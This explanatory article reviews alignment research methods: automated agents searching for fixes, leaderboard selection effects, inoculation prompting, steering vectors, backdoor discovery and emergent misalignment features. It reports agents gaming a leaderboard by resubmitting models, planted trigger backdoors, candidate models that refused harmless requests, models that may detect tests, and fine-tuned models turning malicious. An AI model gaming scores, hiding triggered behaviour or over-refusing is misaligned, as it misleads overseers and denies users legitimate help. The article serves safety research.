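The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks with the model under test.

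The checks for side effects were fairly loose. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but their samples were small enough that a drop of about 11 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* first claimed that the reported methods preserve general capability, and the later version claims that they "largely" do.

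In a further experiment, twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion weights to do better on ten kinds of harm at once. The highest-scoring candidate reached 48.0, while the best one to pass every side-effect check reached 21.6. The higher scorer failed because it refused too many harmless requests, as did 69 of the 73 rejected candidates. If Chen and colleagues hadn't thought to measure refusals, the search would have produced a model that looked much safer but was less useful.

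### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research to propose methods. The participants could spend up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the human researchers never saw a score. Each had to submit a finished idea, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 methods, many revised in response to earlier results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, and a few rounds of adjustment might have changed that. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and that researchers at leading laboratories,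 with more time and better incentives, might have done better.

In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%. But the 85% is an average over the winners of several runs, while the 20% is an average over six human proposals. The agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

The comparison also can't show whether phenotypic or target-based work is better, because neither side did target-based work. The best human and agent ideas for deception were similar: both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. The human author expected the choice of checkpoint to matter more than any training setting, and proposed keeping the checkpoint that contradicted itself least on the worst category of test prompts.

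Chen and colleagues then gave 30 new teams of agents a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that repeated testing mattered more than the starting idea.

### Whether the agents used the models' internals

About 24% of the agents' 1,601 methods used the model's internals by steering its activations. On jailbreaks, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal.

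Sycophancy is the clearest case. There, 74% of the methods in the main run used steering, including the winner. It pushed the model's activations away from a sycophantic direction while the model wrote its answers, then trained the model to give similar answers without the push. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with some techniques forbidden:

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
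|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on example replies, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training to match a frozen copy's probabilities | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

Steering may account for part of the last 8 points, but the unrestricted agents had other extra techniques, and each figure comes from a single search.

The winning deception method changed only the attention components, which carry information between positions in the text, because earlier research had located factual knowledge elsewhere in the model. This choice was a guess about how to avoid a side effect and wasn't based on an identified cause of deception.

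The agents had to finalise each short paper before training, so the papers are unusually good evidence of what the agents believed in advance. Some agents did name a direction before training. But the leaderboard ranked every method by behaviour, so a high-scoring method with no theory would rank above a low-scoring one with a well-founded theory. The study as a whole is therefore best classed as phenotypic, and the methods built around a known direction as mechanism-informed.

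### Why the winning score is usually too good

The winner of a fine-tuning search tends to look better than it is, like the best of the 1,000 steering vectors. Suppose a team fine-tunes 20 versions of a model, and each version gives a bad reply to 5% of prompts. The team tests each version on 100 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest failures.

The probability that one version fails at most twice is

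0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95⁹⁸ ≈ 0.118

The probability that none of the 20 does this well is (1 − 0.118)²⁰, or about 0.08. So there is a 92% chance that the best-scoring version shows a failure rate of 2% or less, and the team may announce that it has cut failures by more than half when picking a version at random would have worked just as well. There is a 53% chance that the best-scoring version shows 1% or less. These figures assume that the versions fail independently, but versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes the effect somewhat smaller.

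The remedy is again to test the winner on fresh prompts, where its expected failure rate returns to 5%. The fresh test should also be larger, because even one version tested alone, with a true failure rate of 5%, has a 12% chance of failing at most twice in 100 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing a rate of 2% or less is close to zero. The team also has to accept the result, because if it then tries the runner-up on the same prompts, those prompts become part of the selection.

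To address this problem, Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen method with Petri, which had played no part in the choice. Some of their agents deliberately exploited the same effect. The researchers caught 39 attempts at cheating, and in 26 of them an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three of its leaderboard.

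The Petri results also suggest that differences between the middle and top of a leaderboard mean little. On deception, where lower audit scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached a limit. Some of the winner's lead on the leaderboard may also have been luck.

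A fresh test set corrects for luck but not for a flaw that the old and new prompts share. In one experiment, the agents saw scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark. Their winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark's test questions, which the agents had never seen. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the latter worse than no training. More questions from the first benchmark would have confirmed the 70.9% without revealing the poor results on the other two.

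A fresh test can also miss rare failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding no failures. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may also detect the fresh one.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the broader worry that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that selection can make this worse by removing the mistakes reviewers can spot and leaving the ones they are likely to miss. The argument mainly concerns tasks without a clear score. Chen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by working only on failures that benchmarks measure, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

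### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is harder to classify because it starts from a theory. Developers often have training data that teaches something useful along with a bad habit. They add an instruction asking for the bad habit to each training prompt, fine-tune as usual, and then use the model without the instruction.

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the finished model replied in English but still often used capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique on sycophancy. The users in their training data always solved the maths problems correctly, so a model trained on it learned to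 agree with users. When the training prompts stated that the user was right, the finished model usually agreed with wrong answers less often.

The theory is that the instruction makes the bad habit less surprising. Without the instruction, the optimiser has to make Spanish more probable in general to fit the Spanish examples. If the instruction has already made Spanish probable, less has to change. Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a model that "You are Bob" goes with Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with "You are Alice" and capital letters, so support for the theory is mixed.

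Developers use this theory to write candidate instructions that describe the habit, then rank them by the model's behaviour. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying each instruction on the model before training and choosing the one that most strongly produces the habit. In four comparisons, how strongly an instruction produced the habit correlated with its later success, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, no instruction produced the habit before training, so this measure could not rank them, but the technique still worked.

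Nobody named an internal cause before the search. Tan and colleagues list the fact that inoculation prompting requires no intervention on the model's internals as an advantage. It also seems unlikely that either group would have dropped the technique if the theory had failed. Tan and colleagues call some of their results mysterious and leave a fuller explanation to later work. Inoculation prompting is therefore phenotypic by the four questions.

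The middle, mechanism-informed class is more useful if reserved for approaches that use knowledge of the model's internals. In ordinary English, a theory of how training generalises could reasonably be called a theory of mechanism. But if relying on such a theory were enough, adversarial training would qualify too, because its users believe that practice on attacks carries over to new attacks, and hardly any technique would be left in the phenotypic class.

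Later work found that the habit often remains in the model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied the technique in reinforcement learning. The models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction present and almost never without it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. After inoculation, none did so under normal conditions, but 90% did when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. Close paraphrases also brought the behaviour back. An evaluation without such a prompt would miss this, no matter how many new questions it contained.

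Researchers have begun to look inside the models for the reason, much as drug researchers looked for ezetimibe's target after they had the drug. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt tends to bring the habit back more strongly when its activations are close to those under the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did.

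Two papers test possible fixes. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains the model further to give its normal replies even when the inoculation prompt is present. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the words of the instruction with a specially trained token that users can't type. In its main tests, typing the habit's ordinary English name brought back bad answers 12 to 32% of the time after standard inoculation and at most 8% of the time after the new version. On one of the three models, OLMo, the new version also lost part of the behaviour that the training was supposed to teach.

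## Steering vectors found by their effect on behaviour

A phenotypic approach can also change a model's activations instead of its weights. The clearest example is an optimised steering vector. Researchers start with an arbitrary vector and adjust it until adding it to the activations makes the model write what they want.

### Training a vector instead of a model

To optimise a steering vector, researchers freeze every weight and treat the vector *v* as the only thing that can change. They pick a layer, a prompt *x* and a reply *y* that they would like to see, such as one that mentions the missing rent. The loss is

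*L*(*v*) = −log *p*(*y*|*x*, *v*)

where *p*(*y*|*x*, *v*) is the probability of that reply when *v* is added at the chosen layer. A program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how *L* would change if each number in *v* rose slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, ∇*L*, and the program takes a small step against it:

*v* ← *v* − *η*∇*L*(*v*)

Here *η* sets the step size. Each repetition should make the reply a little more probable. The approach is phenotypic because nobody has to interpret the internals that the calculation passes through.

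In an early study, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tried the method on single sentences, using a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. They trained a separate vector of at most 768 numbers for each sentence, drawing the sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. They then gave the model only the vector and a start-of-text marker, and scored its output with BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts and gives 100 for a perfect match.

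Adding the vector at the sixth of the model's twelve layers gave an average score of 100, and adding it only at the first position still gave 99.8. Adding the vector before the first layer lowered the score to 34, and adding it after the last layer lowered it to 7.

They also tested whether the starting point mattered by training eight vectors from different random starts for each of 64 sentences. For 63 of the sentences, all eight vectors reproduced the text perfectly. In a plot of the vectors for 20 sentences, each sentence's eight vectors formed a tight cluster. The average of the eight worked almost as well as any one of them.

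Subramani and colleagues conclude that the information needed to produce a sentence is already in the model. That may be partly true, but a vector of 768 adjustable numbers can also add a lot of information to the model. If a method is flexible enough to make a model write nearly any sentence, its success is little evidence of how the model would produce that sentence unaided.

### From one sentence to a general habit

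A safety team would want a vector that changes a behaviour across many conversations. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained vectors for behaviours such as seeking power or inventing facts. They did this because vectors computed from contrasting examples sometimes had little effect on what the model went on to write. In one example, they added such a vector for wealth-seeking and supplied the answer "keep the buried gold secret", but the model still recommended honesty.

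Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation, uses pairs of complete replies to the same question. One reply, *y*₁, shows the habit and the other, *y*₂, shows its opposite. Each reply gets a score for how much the vector raises its probability:

*s*(*y*) = *β* log [*p*(*y*|*x*, *v*) / *p*(*y*|*x*)]

The training then lowers −log σ(*s*(*y*₁) − *s*(*y*₂)), the loss used to train a reward model in RLHF, with *s* in place of the reward. The substitution comes from direct preference optimisation, a fine-tuning method that skips the reward model. It works because the best possible RLHF model satisfies π ∝ ρ · *e*^(*r*/*β*). Solving for the reward gives *r* = *β* log(π/ρ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from the other's.

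Training starts with *v* = 0, so both scores are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Each step randomly either adds *v* and favours *y*₁ or subtracts *v* and favours *y*₂. The same vector should therefore strengthen the behaviour when added and weaken it when subtracted.

Cao and colleagues tested this mainly on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, adding each vector at the fifteenth layer. GPT-4 rated how strongly the replies showed each behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 4.

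| Habit | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Seeking wealth | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| Accepting less helpful, harmless and honest goals | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| Inventing facts | 1.37 | 2.64 |

For safety, subtracting the power-seeking vector is more useful than adding it. Subtracting it lowered the power-seeking rating from 1.67 to 1.2, which is most of the possible reduction on a scale that starts at 1.

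The check for side effects was a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 1,710 questions. Accuracy was 45.9% without a vector and between 45.4% and 46.0% with each of the four vectors added or subtracted. This suggests that the vectors did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but a multiple-choice test can't detect changes in tone or in how readily the model refuses.

Researchers still use the simpler method of subtracting averages as well as optimisation. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) propose computing the averages from the examples that developers used to fine-tune the model. To test this, they made a vector from each of seven datasets and measured how reliably it could switch a model between refusing and complying. On Tülu-3-8B, the scores ranged from 0.730 to 0.990 out of 1, so the choice of examples matters a lot.

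The evidence for using the model's own training data is more mixed. The best vector came from that data, but a vector from an outside dataset came second with a score of 0.977, ahead of the other two vectors from the model's own data. The dataset that produced the best vector also produced the best one for a Llama model that isn't known to have trained on it, so it may simply be a good dataset. The scoring is also lenient, because Bodin and colleagues count a prompt as switched if any of the steering strengths they tried worked. Their theory suggests where to look for good vectors, but they still compare the vectors by what the model does.

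### A screen without a chosen disease

All these searches begin with a behaviour that someone wants. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) describes a search that begins without one, much like giving a library of compounds to healthy cells and recording whatever changes.

The search adds a vector at an early layer, such as the sixth, and trains it to change the activations at a later layer, such as the tenth, as much as possible. In a simple form, the objective is to maximise

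Σₜ ‖*g*ₜ(*v*) − *g*ₜ(0)‖², with ‖*v*‖ = *R*

Here *g*ₜ(*v*) is the list of activations at the later layer and position *t* when *v* is added, and *g*ₜ(0) is the list without it. ‖ ‖ is the size of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The search repeats from new random starts, often requiring each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the earlier ones. Someone then generates text with each vector and reads it.

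The vector's fixed size *R* needs tuning. If it's too small, nothing happens, and if it's too large, the model produces gibberish. For most of the examples Mack and Turner tried, a range of sizes in between produced fluent text that differed from the model's normal reply. Random vectors of the same size usually only reworded that reply. Mack and Turner suggest that networks tolerate random noise well, so a small vector with a large effect probably points in a direction that later layers use.

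This search is phenotypic, although its internal training signal makes it an odd case for the working criterion. Nobody names a cause, and the internal measurement only produces a set of vectors that are likely to change the model's behaviour. People then pick out the interesting ones by reading the replies.

Most of the 32 vectors trained on a single prompt for Qwen, a chat model with 14 billion weights, only reworded the reply. One of the exceptions made the model treat every question as if it were about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, the model recommended raw fish, and when asked about mining diamonds, it explained which tools to craft. Another vector did the same for the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, so the model answered a question about becoming invisible with a list of spells.

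The Minecraft vector steered the model to the right subject but also damaged some of its knowledge of the game. With the vector added, the model's answer was to tame wolves with fish, which doesn't work in Minecraft. Without the vector, its answer to a question about wolves in Minecraft correctly mentioned bones.

To test the search against known answers, Mack and Turner planted two hidden behaviours in smaller Qwen models. The models learned to solve arithmetic problems step by step, but to say they loved cheese if a problem started with 0 + 0 and to repeat a hateful phrase if it started with 0 + 1. Mack and Turner then trained 100 vectors on a single problem that triggered neither behaviour. In the base model, 3 of the 100 vectors produced the hateful phrase and 2 produced the cheese response. In the chat model, 2 produced the hateful phrase and 1 produced the cheese response.

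A hit rate of 1 to 3% is enough when a single hit exposes the behaviour and the person reading the output recognises it. Declarations of love for cheese are easy to recognise, but the post also reports failures with subtler planted behaviours. The search settings also needed adjusting by hand, which is easier for someone who already knows what behaviour was planted.

Other vectors produced mixtures, such as a sum that turned into a detective story with the two numbers as suspects. One vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, was useful because it made a base model work through problems in steps and raised the model's accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%. The training objective did not include accuracy.

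### More than 800 vectors that make a model write code

Another of these searches produced a vector that made a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model answer in Python code. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) trained a second vector, added at layer 8, to produce the same average activations at layer 16 as the first. After each training step, he removed any part of the new vector that lay along the first, which kept the two orthogonal. Each later vector had to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

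Each vector in this model has 2,048 entries, so at most 2,048 of them can be mutually orthogonal. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, even on prompts other than the one used in training. The 893rd produced something like JavaScript. By about the 1,030th, most no longer produced code, and the last ones shrank towards zero.

For about the first 700 new vectors, the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities with the new vector and with the original stayed close to zero. But the new vectors had a size of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and those scaled down to size 7 had no visible effect.

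The result is surprising if the model has only one "write code" direction and the original vector lies along it, because a vector at right angles to that direction has no component along it and shouldn't produce code.

### A toy case with two activations

Suppose a toy model has only two activations, and the behaviour depends on the sum of the two entries of *v*. This sum is the dot product *a*·*v* with *a* = (1, 1), since a dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose also that a side effect depends only on the first entry, which is *b*·*v* with *b* = (1, 0).

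| Vector *v* | Behaviour *a*·*v* | Side effect *b*·*v* | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (3, −1) | 2 | 3 | 3.16 |

The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) are orthogonal but have the same score. A search based only on behaviour therefore ranks them equally, although the first has a side effect of 2 and the second has none. More generally, every vector of the form (1 + *s*, 1 − *s*) scores 2, and its side effect, 1 + *s*, can be any number.

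The smallest vector that scores 2 is (1, 1), and it points along *a*, the direction that determines the behaviour. A preference for small vectors would therefore help find the cause in this toy model. But it wouldn't lead to the safest intervention, (0, 2), which is larger but has no side effect.

If the behaviour depends on a single sum of 2,048 activations, the vector can change in 2,047 independent directions without altering the score.

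### Competing explanations of the 800 vectors

The toy case suggests that the model might have one direction for code, *d*, and that each of the 800 vectors contains a little of it. This would explain why the later vectors had to be larger. The average of the first 20 vectors produced no code, probably because it was too small. Averaging *n* orthogonal vectors of equal size divides the size by √*n*, so 20 vectors of size 20 have an average of size 4.5. Averages scaled back up did produce code, which also fits a shared direction.

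Because the vectors are mutually orthogonal, they cannot all align closely with *d*. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. For any set of mutually orthogonal vectors, the squares of their cosines with *d* add up to at most 1, so at least one of 800 such vectors must have a cosine with *d* of no more than 1/√800, or about 0.035.

That is very little, since a random vector with 2,048 entries typically has a cosine of about 0.022, positive or negative, with any given direction. If only the amount of *d* mattered, about 5% of random vectors of size 20 should make the model write code, which would be easy to test. If they don't, the trained vectors must have something else in common, perhaps that the rest of each vector doesn't interfere with writing code.

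A second explanation is that the layers between 8 and 16 turn many different inputs into similar outputs in a way that no single direction describes. Someone who reran the experiment's code on a new prompt found that the layer-16 activations pointed in nearly the same direction whichever code vector was added, but not when random vectors were added. The code vectors had been trained to match at layer 16, which partly explains the agreement, but they had not been trained on this prompt.

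The model might also store common ideas many times, so that it can combine them with other ideas without interference. If so, rarer ideas should have fewer working vectors. Jacob G-W thought at first that they did, because there seemed to be fewer equivalents for a vector that made the model speak as an alien and for one that made it pose science problems. After reading more of the outputs, he found about 800 for each of those too, which counts against the hypothesis.

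The vectors may instead push the activations into states that never arise in normal use, a possibility their large size supports. Jacob G-W suggests letting the model write a lot of code without steering and checking whether its activations ever point strongly along any of the 800 vectors. If they don't, the vectors produce code through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Finally, each vector might stand for a different word common in code, such as "class" or "def". Once the model has written one such word, it will probably continue in code. There would then be hundreds of real causes. But mixtures of such vectors wouldn't necessarily produce code, so the fact that the rescaled averages do is some evidence against this explanation.

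The first two explanations fit the results best, and both could be partly right. Neither requires the model to contain 800 separate mechanisms for writing code.

The tight clusters that Subramani and colleagues found may be consistent with this. Their vectors had to reproduce an exact sentence, which restricts a vector much more than a general request for code does, and nothing in their training pushed the vectors apart. Ordinary optimisation may keep returning to one small region even when there are solutions elsewhere, so agreement between several runs is weak evidence that the solution is unique.

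### Inferring a cause from a vector that works

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this kind of ambiguity into a general argument. For a small vector *v*, the change in the model's output scores is approximately *Jv*, where *J* is a matrix that records how each output score responds to each activation. If *J* maps some vector *w* to zero, then

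*J*(*v* + *w*) = *Jv* + *Jw* = *Jv*

so *v* and *v* + *w* produce the same outputs, and no test of the outputs can reveal which one is "the" direction for the behaviour. The argument is sound as far as the approximation holds, which is only for small vectors.

It describes a milder problem than the toy case, because adding *w* leaves every output unchanged and so can't introduce a side effect in the text. In the toy case, the vectors have the same effect on the one behaviour that someone measured but different effects on another.

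Their experiments seem to illustrate the toy case better than they illustrate the theorem. They made vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in a Llama model and a Qwen model, then added random orthogonal vectors to them. The trait scores barely changed, with an average difference of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. A difference below 0.2 is usually considered negligible.

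The raw output scores did change, however. For formality in Qwen, steering moved them by a distance of 43.7, and adding an orthogonal vector of the same size moved them by another 40.9. The text may therefore have changed in ways that a measure of formality doesn't pick up.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also found similar sentiment scores with two sentiment vectors in Llama that pointed in partly opposite directions (their cosine was −0.54). They take this as striking evidence that very different vectors can be equivalent, but it could also mean that neither vector changed the sentiment much.

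Many different vectors can get similar scores on an evaluation of flattery, and the one the optimiser returns may also make the model terse or careless with arithmetic. A team can stay within a phenotypic approach and train many vectors, keep those that score about equally well on flattery, and choose the one with the fewest side effects. It can also try to remove the harmful part of a vector while keeping the intended effect, as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports doing. Both remedies work only for side effects that someone thinks to measure.

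The team needs different evidence to claim that its vector points along the cause of flattery. Adding the vector shows that later layers respond to that direction, but not that the model relies on it when it flatters someone without steering. Ablation can help to test that. In the toy model, (2, 0) and *a* looked equally good when the team added them, but removing them has different effects. Suppose the activations during ordinary flattery are (1, 1), which gives a score of 2. Removing the part that lies along (2, 0) leaves (0, 1), and the score falls only to 1. Removing the part that lies along *a* leaves (0, 0), and the score falls to 0.

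## Locating an internal mechanism and acting on it

A team that already has a working steering vector can use ablation to find out whether the model relies on that direction. A target-based team runs such tests before it builds anything. It proposes a component that might cause the bad behaviour, confirms this by experiment and alters the component. Then it runs the evaluation to see whether the behaviour has improved and whether anything else has got worse.

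### Testing a suspected cause

Activation patching copies a component's activations from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers run the model on that prompt and save the component's activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

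Suppose the score is the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". It might be 3 on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run), −1 on the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run) and 2 on the Colosseum prompt with the patch. The normalised effect is

(patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1))/(3 − (−1)) = 0.75

The component therefore restores three quarters of the difference between the two prompts. The effects of several components don't have to add up to 1, because if two components pass the same information along in sequence, patching either one may restore the whole difference.

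Directional ablation removes a single direction *u* from the activations, using the formula given earlier, *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*. With *h* = (2, 1) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so

*h*′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along *u*, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

Researchers can also patch along a single direction. They measure how much of *u* the clean run contains, call this amount *p*, and replace *h* with *h* + (*p* − *h*·*u*)*u*. If *p* = 5, the example becomes (3.8, 3.4). Directional ablation is the special case where *p* = 0.

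Patching can show that a component is enough to change the model's answer, and ablation can show that the model needs that component.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used ablation to correct a classifier that wrongly relied on gender. The classifier predicted from a short biography whether the person was a professor or a nurse. It was built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it could have scored perfectly on that data using gender alone.

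Their method, SHIFT, begins by finding the features that the classifier uses. Testing each feature by ablation would take a separate run for each one, so they estimated the effects from gradients:

effect ≈ gradient × change in activation

If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of a feature's activation, lowering the activation from 4 to 0 should lower the score by about 2. This estimate is poor for some early layers, so the gradient was averaged over ten points between the old and new activations.

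This produced a circuit of 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the texts that activated it most strongly and looked at which words became more or less probable when they ablated it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

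| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and further training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without the 55 features that most affect gender prediction | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

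Guessing gender would give 50% accuracy, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the classifier's reliance on it. The people who judged the features did not use the balanced data. For comparison, Marks and colleagues used that data to pick the 55 features with the largest measured effect on gender prediction. Both sets of 55 came from the same 67 features, so they share at least 43. The set chosen by people still gave better accuracy in the worst group, which suggests that knowing what a feature means can add something to measuring its effect.

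The experiment was small and somewhat artificial. Its sparse autoencoders left 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and people can't judge what the features don't capture.

A circuit small enough to read may leave out much of the computation. To measure this, Marks and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to its average value and calculate the fraction of the model's performance that remains, which is similar to the fraction used for patching. On tests of subject-verb agreement, circuits of fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the performance, while circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But for one of the harder sentence types, a circuit of 86 features and error terms that they examined in detail scored only 0.21.

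### Emergent misalignment and the features behind it

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* recounts the original finding, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the code examples mentioned none of these subjects.

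In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with other training data and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

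The search for a cause started with 2.1 million features from a sparse autoencoder at the model's middle layer:

1. The researchers ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned replies, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
2. They added each of these features to the original model's activations and measured how often it then gave malicious or unethical replies. They adjusted the strength for the best candidates so that no more than 10% of replies were incoherent.
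3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects. Subtracting these from the misaligned models' activations reduced the misalignment.
4. Only then did they work out what the features represented.

The most powerful feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

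Their explanation is that the model learns about many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad car advice, so fine-tuning can fit the examples by strengthening that character. The model then behaves badly on other subjects too. The researchers also trained a reasoning model by rewarding bad answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona", which fits the explanation.

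The misalignment probably has more than one cause, however. Adding the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. No misaligned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

The features could also be a consequence of misalignment that researchers happened to find in already misaligned models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a persona subspace, a small set of directions, before any misaligned model exists. It then compares interventions on this subspace with interventions on random subspaces of the same size. This gives better evidence of a pre-existing cause than selecting a feature by looking at the misaligned model.

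The finding also seems to apply beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open-weight models. Adding a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's replies misaligned, and steering also returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment. To trace the features' origins, they searched a million web documents and retrieved stories about villains, domination and characters who cause harm.

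Identifying the toxic persona feature made it possible to detect misalignment earlier. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

The repair that Wang and colleagues tested most fully was retraining, which didn't use the feature. They trained their insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. This left 0.1% misalignment, which was a single ambiguous reply. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%. *Conditional misalignment* includes this kind of retraining, like inoculation prompting, among the repairs after which the bad behaviour can still appear when a prompt contains the right cue.

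### Blocking the features during training

Another way to use the features is to prevent them from growing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *BLOCK-EM*. They cite concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) as earlier work that uses interpretability to constrain a model's representations during training. BLOCK-EM selects its features automatically, unlike methods that start from concepts someone has specified.

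The search resembles OpenAI's. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the original model with a version they had trained on bad financial advice, and tested whether each candidate feature could cause misalignment in the original and reduce it in the misaligned version. They kept 20 features from layer 20 of the model's 32.

They then started again from the original model and trained it on the bad advice with an extra penalty. Let *z* be a feature's activation in the model in training and *z*₀ its activation in a frozen copy of the original. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

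max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²

If *z*₀ = 2, the penalty is 9 when *z* has risen to 5 and zero when *z* has fallen to 1. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus *λ* times the total penalty, so a larger *λ* blocks the features more strongly.

The task was unusually hard because the model had to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming malicious elsewhere. Ordinary training made 40% of its replies to unrelated prompts misaligned. With *λ* = 1,000, that share fell to 21% and the replies stayed coherent. With *λ* = 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the replies were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 gave a better compromise. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and coherence stayed close to normal.

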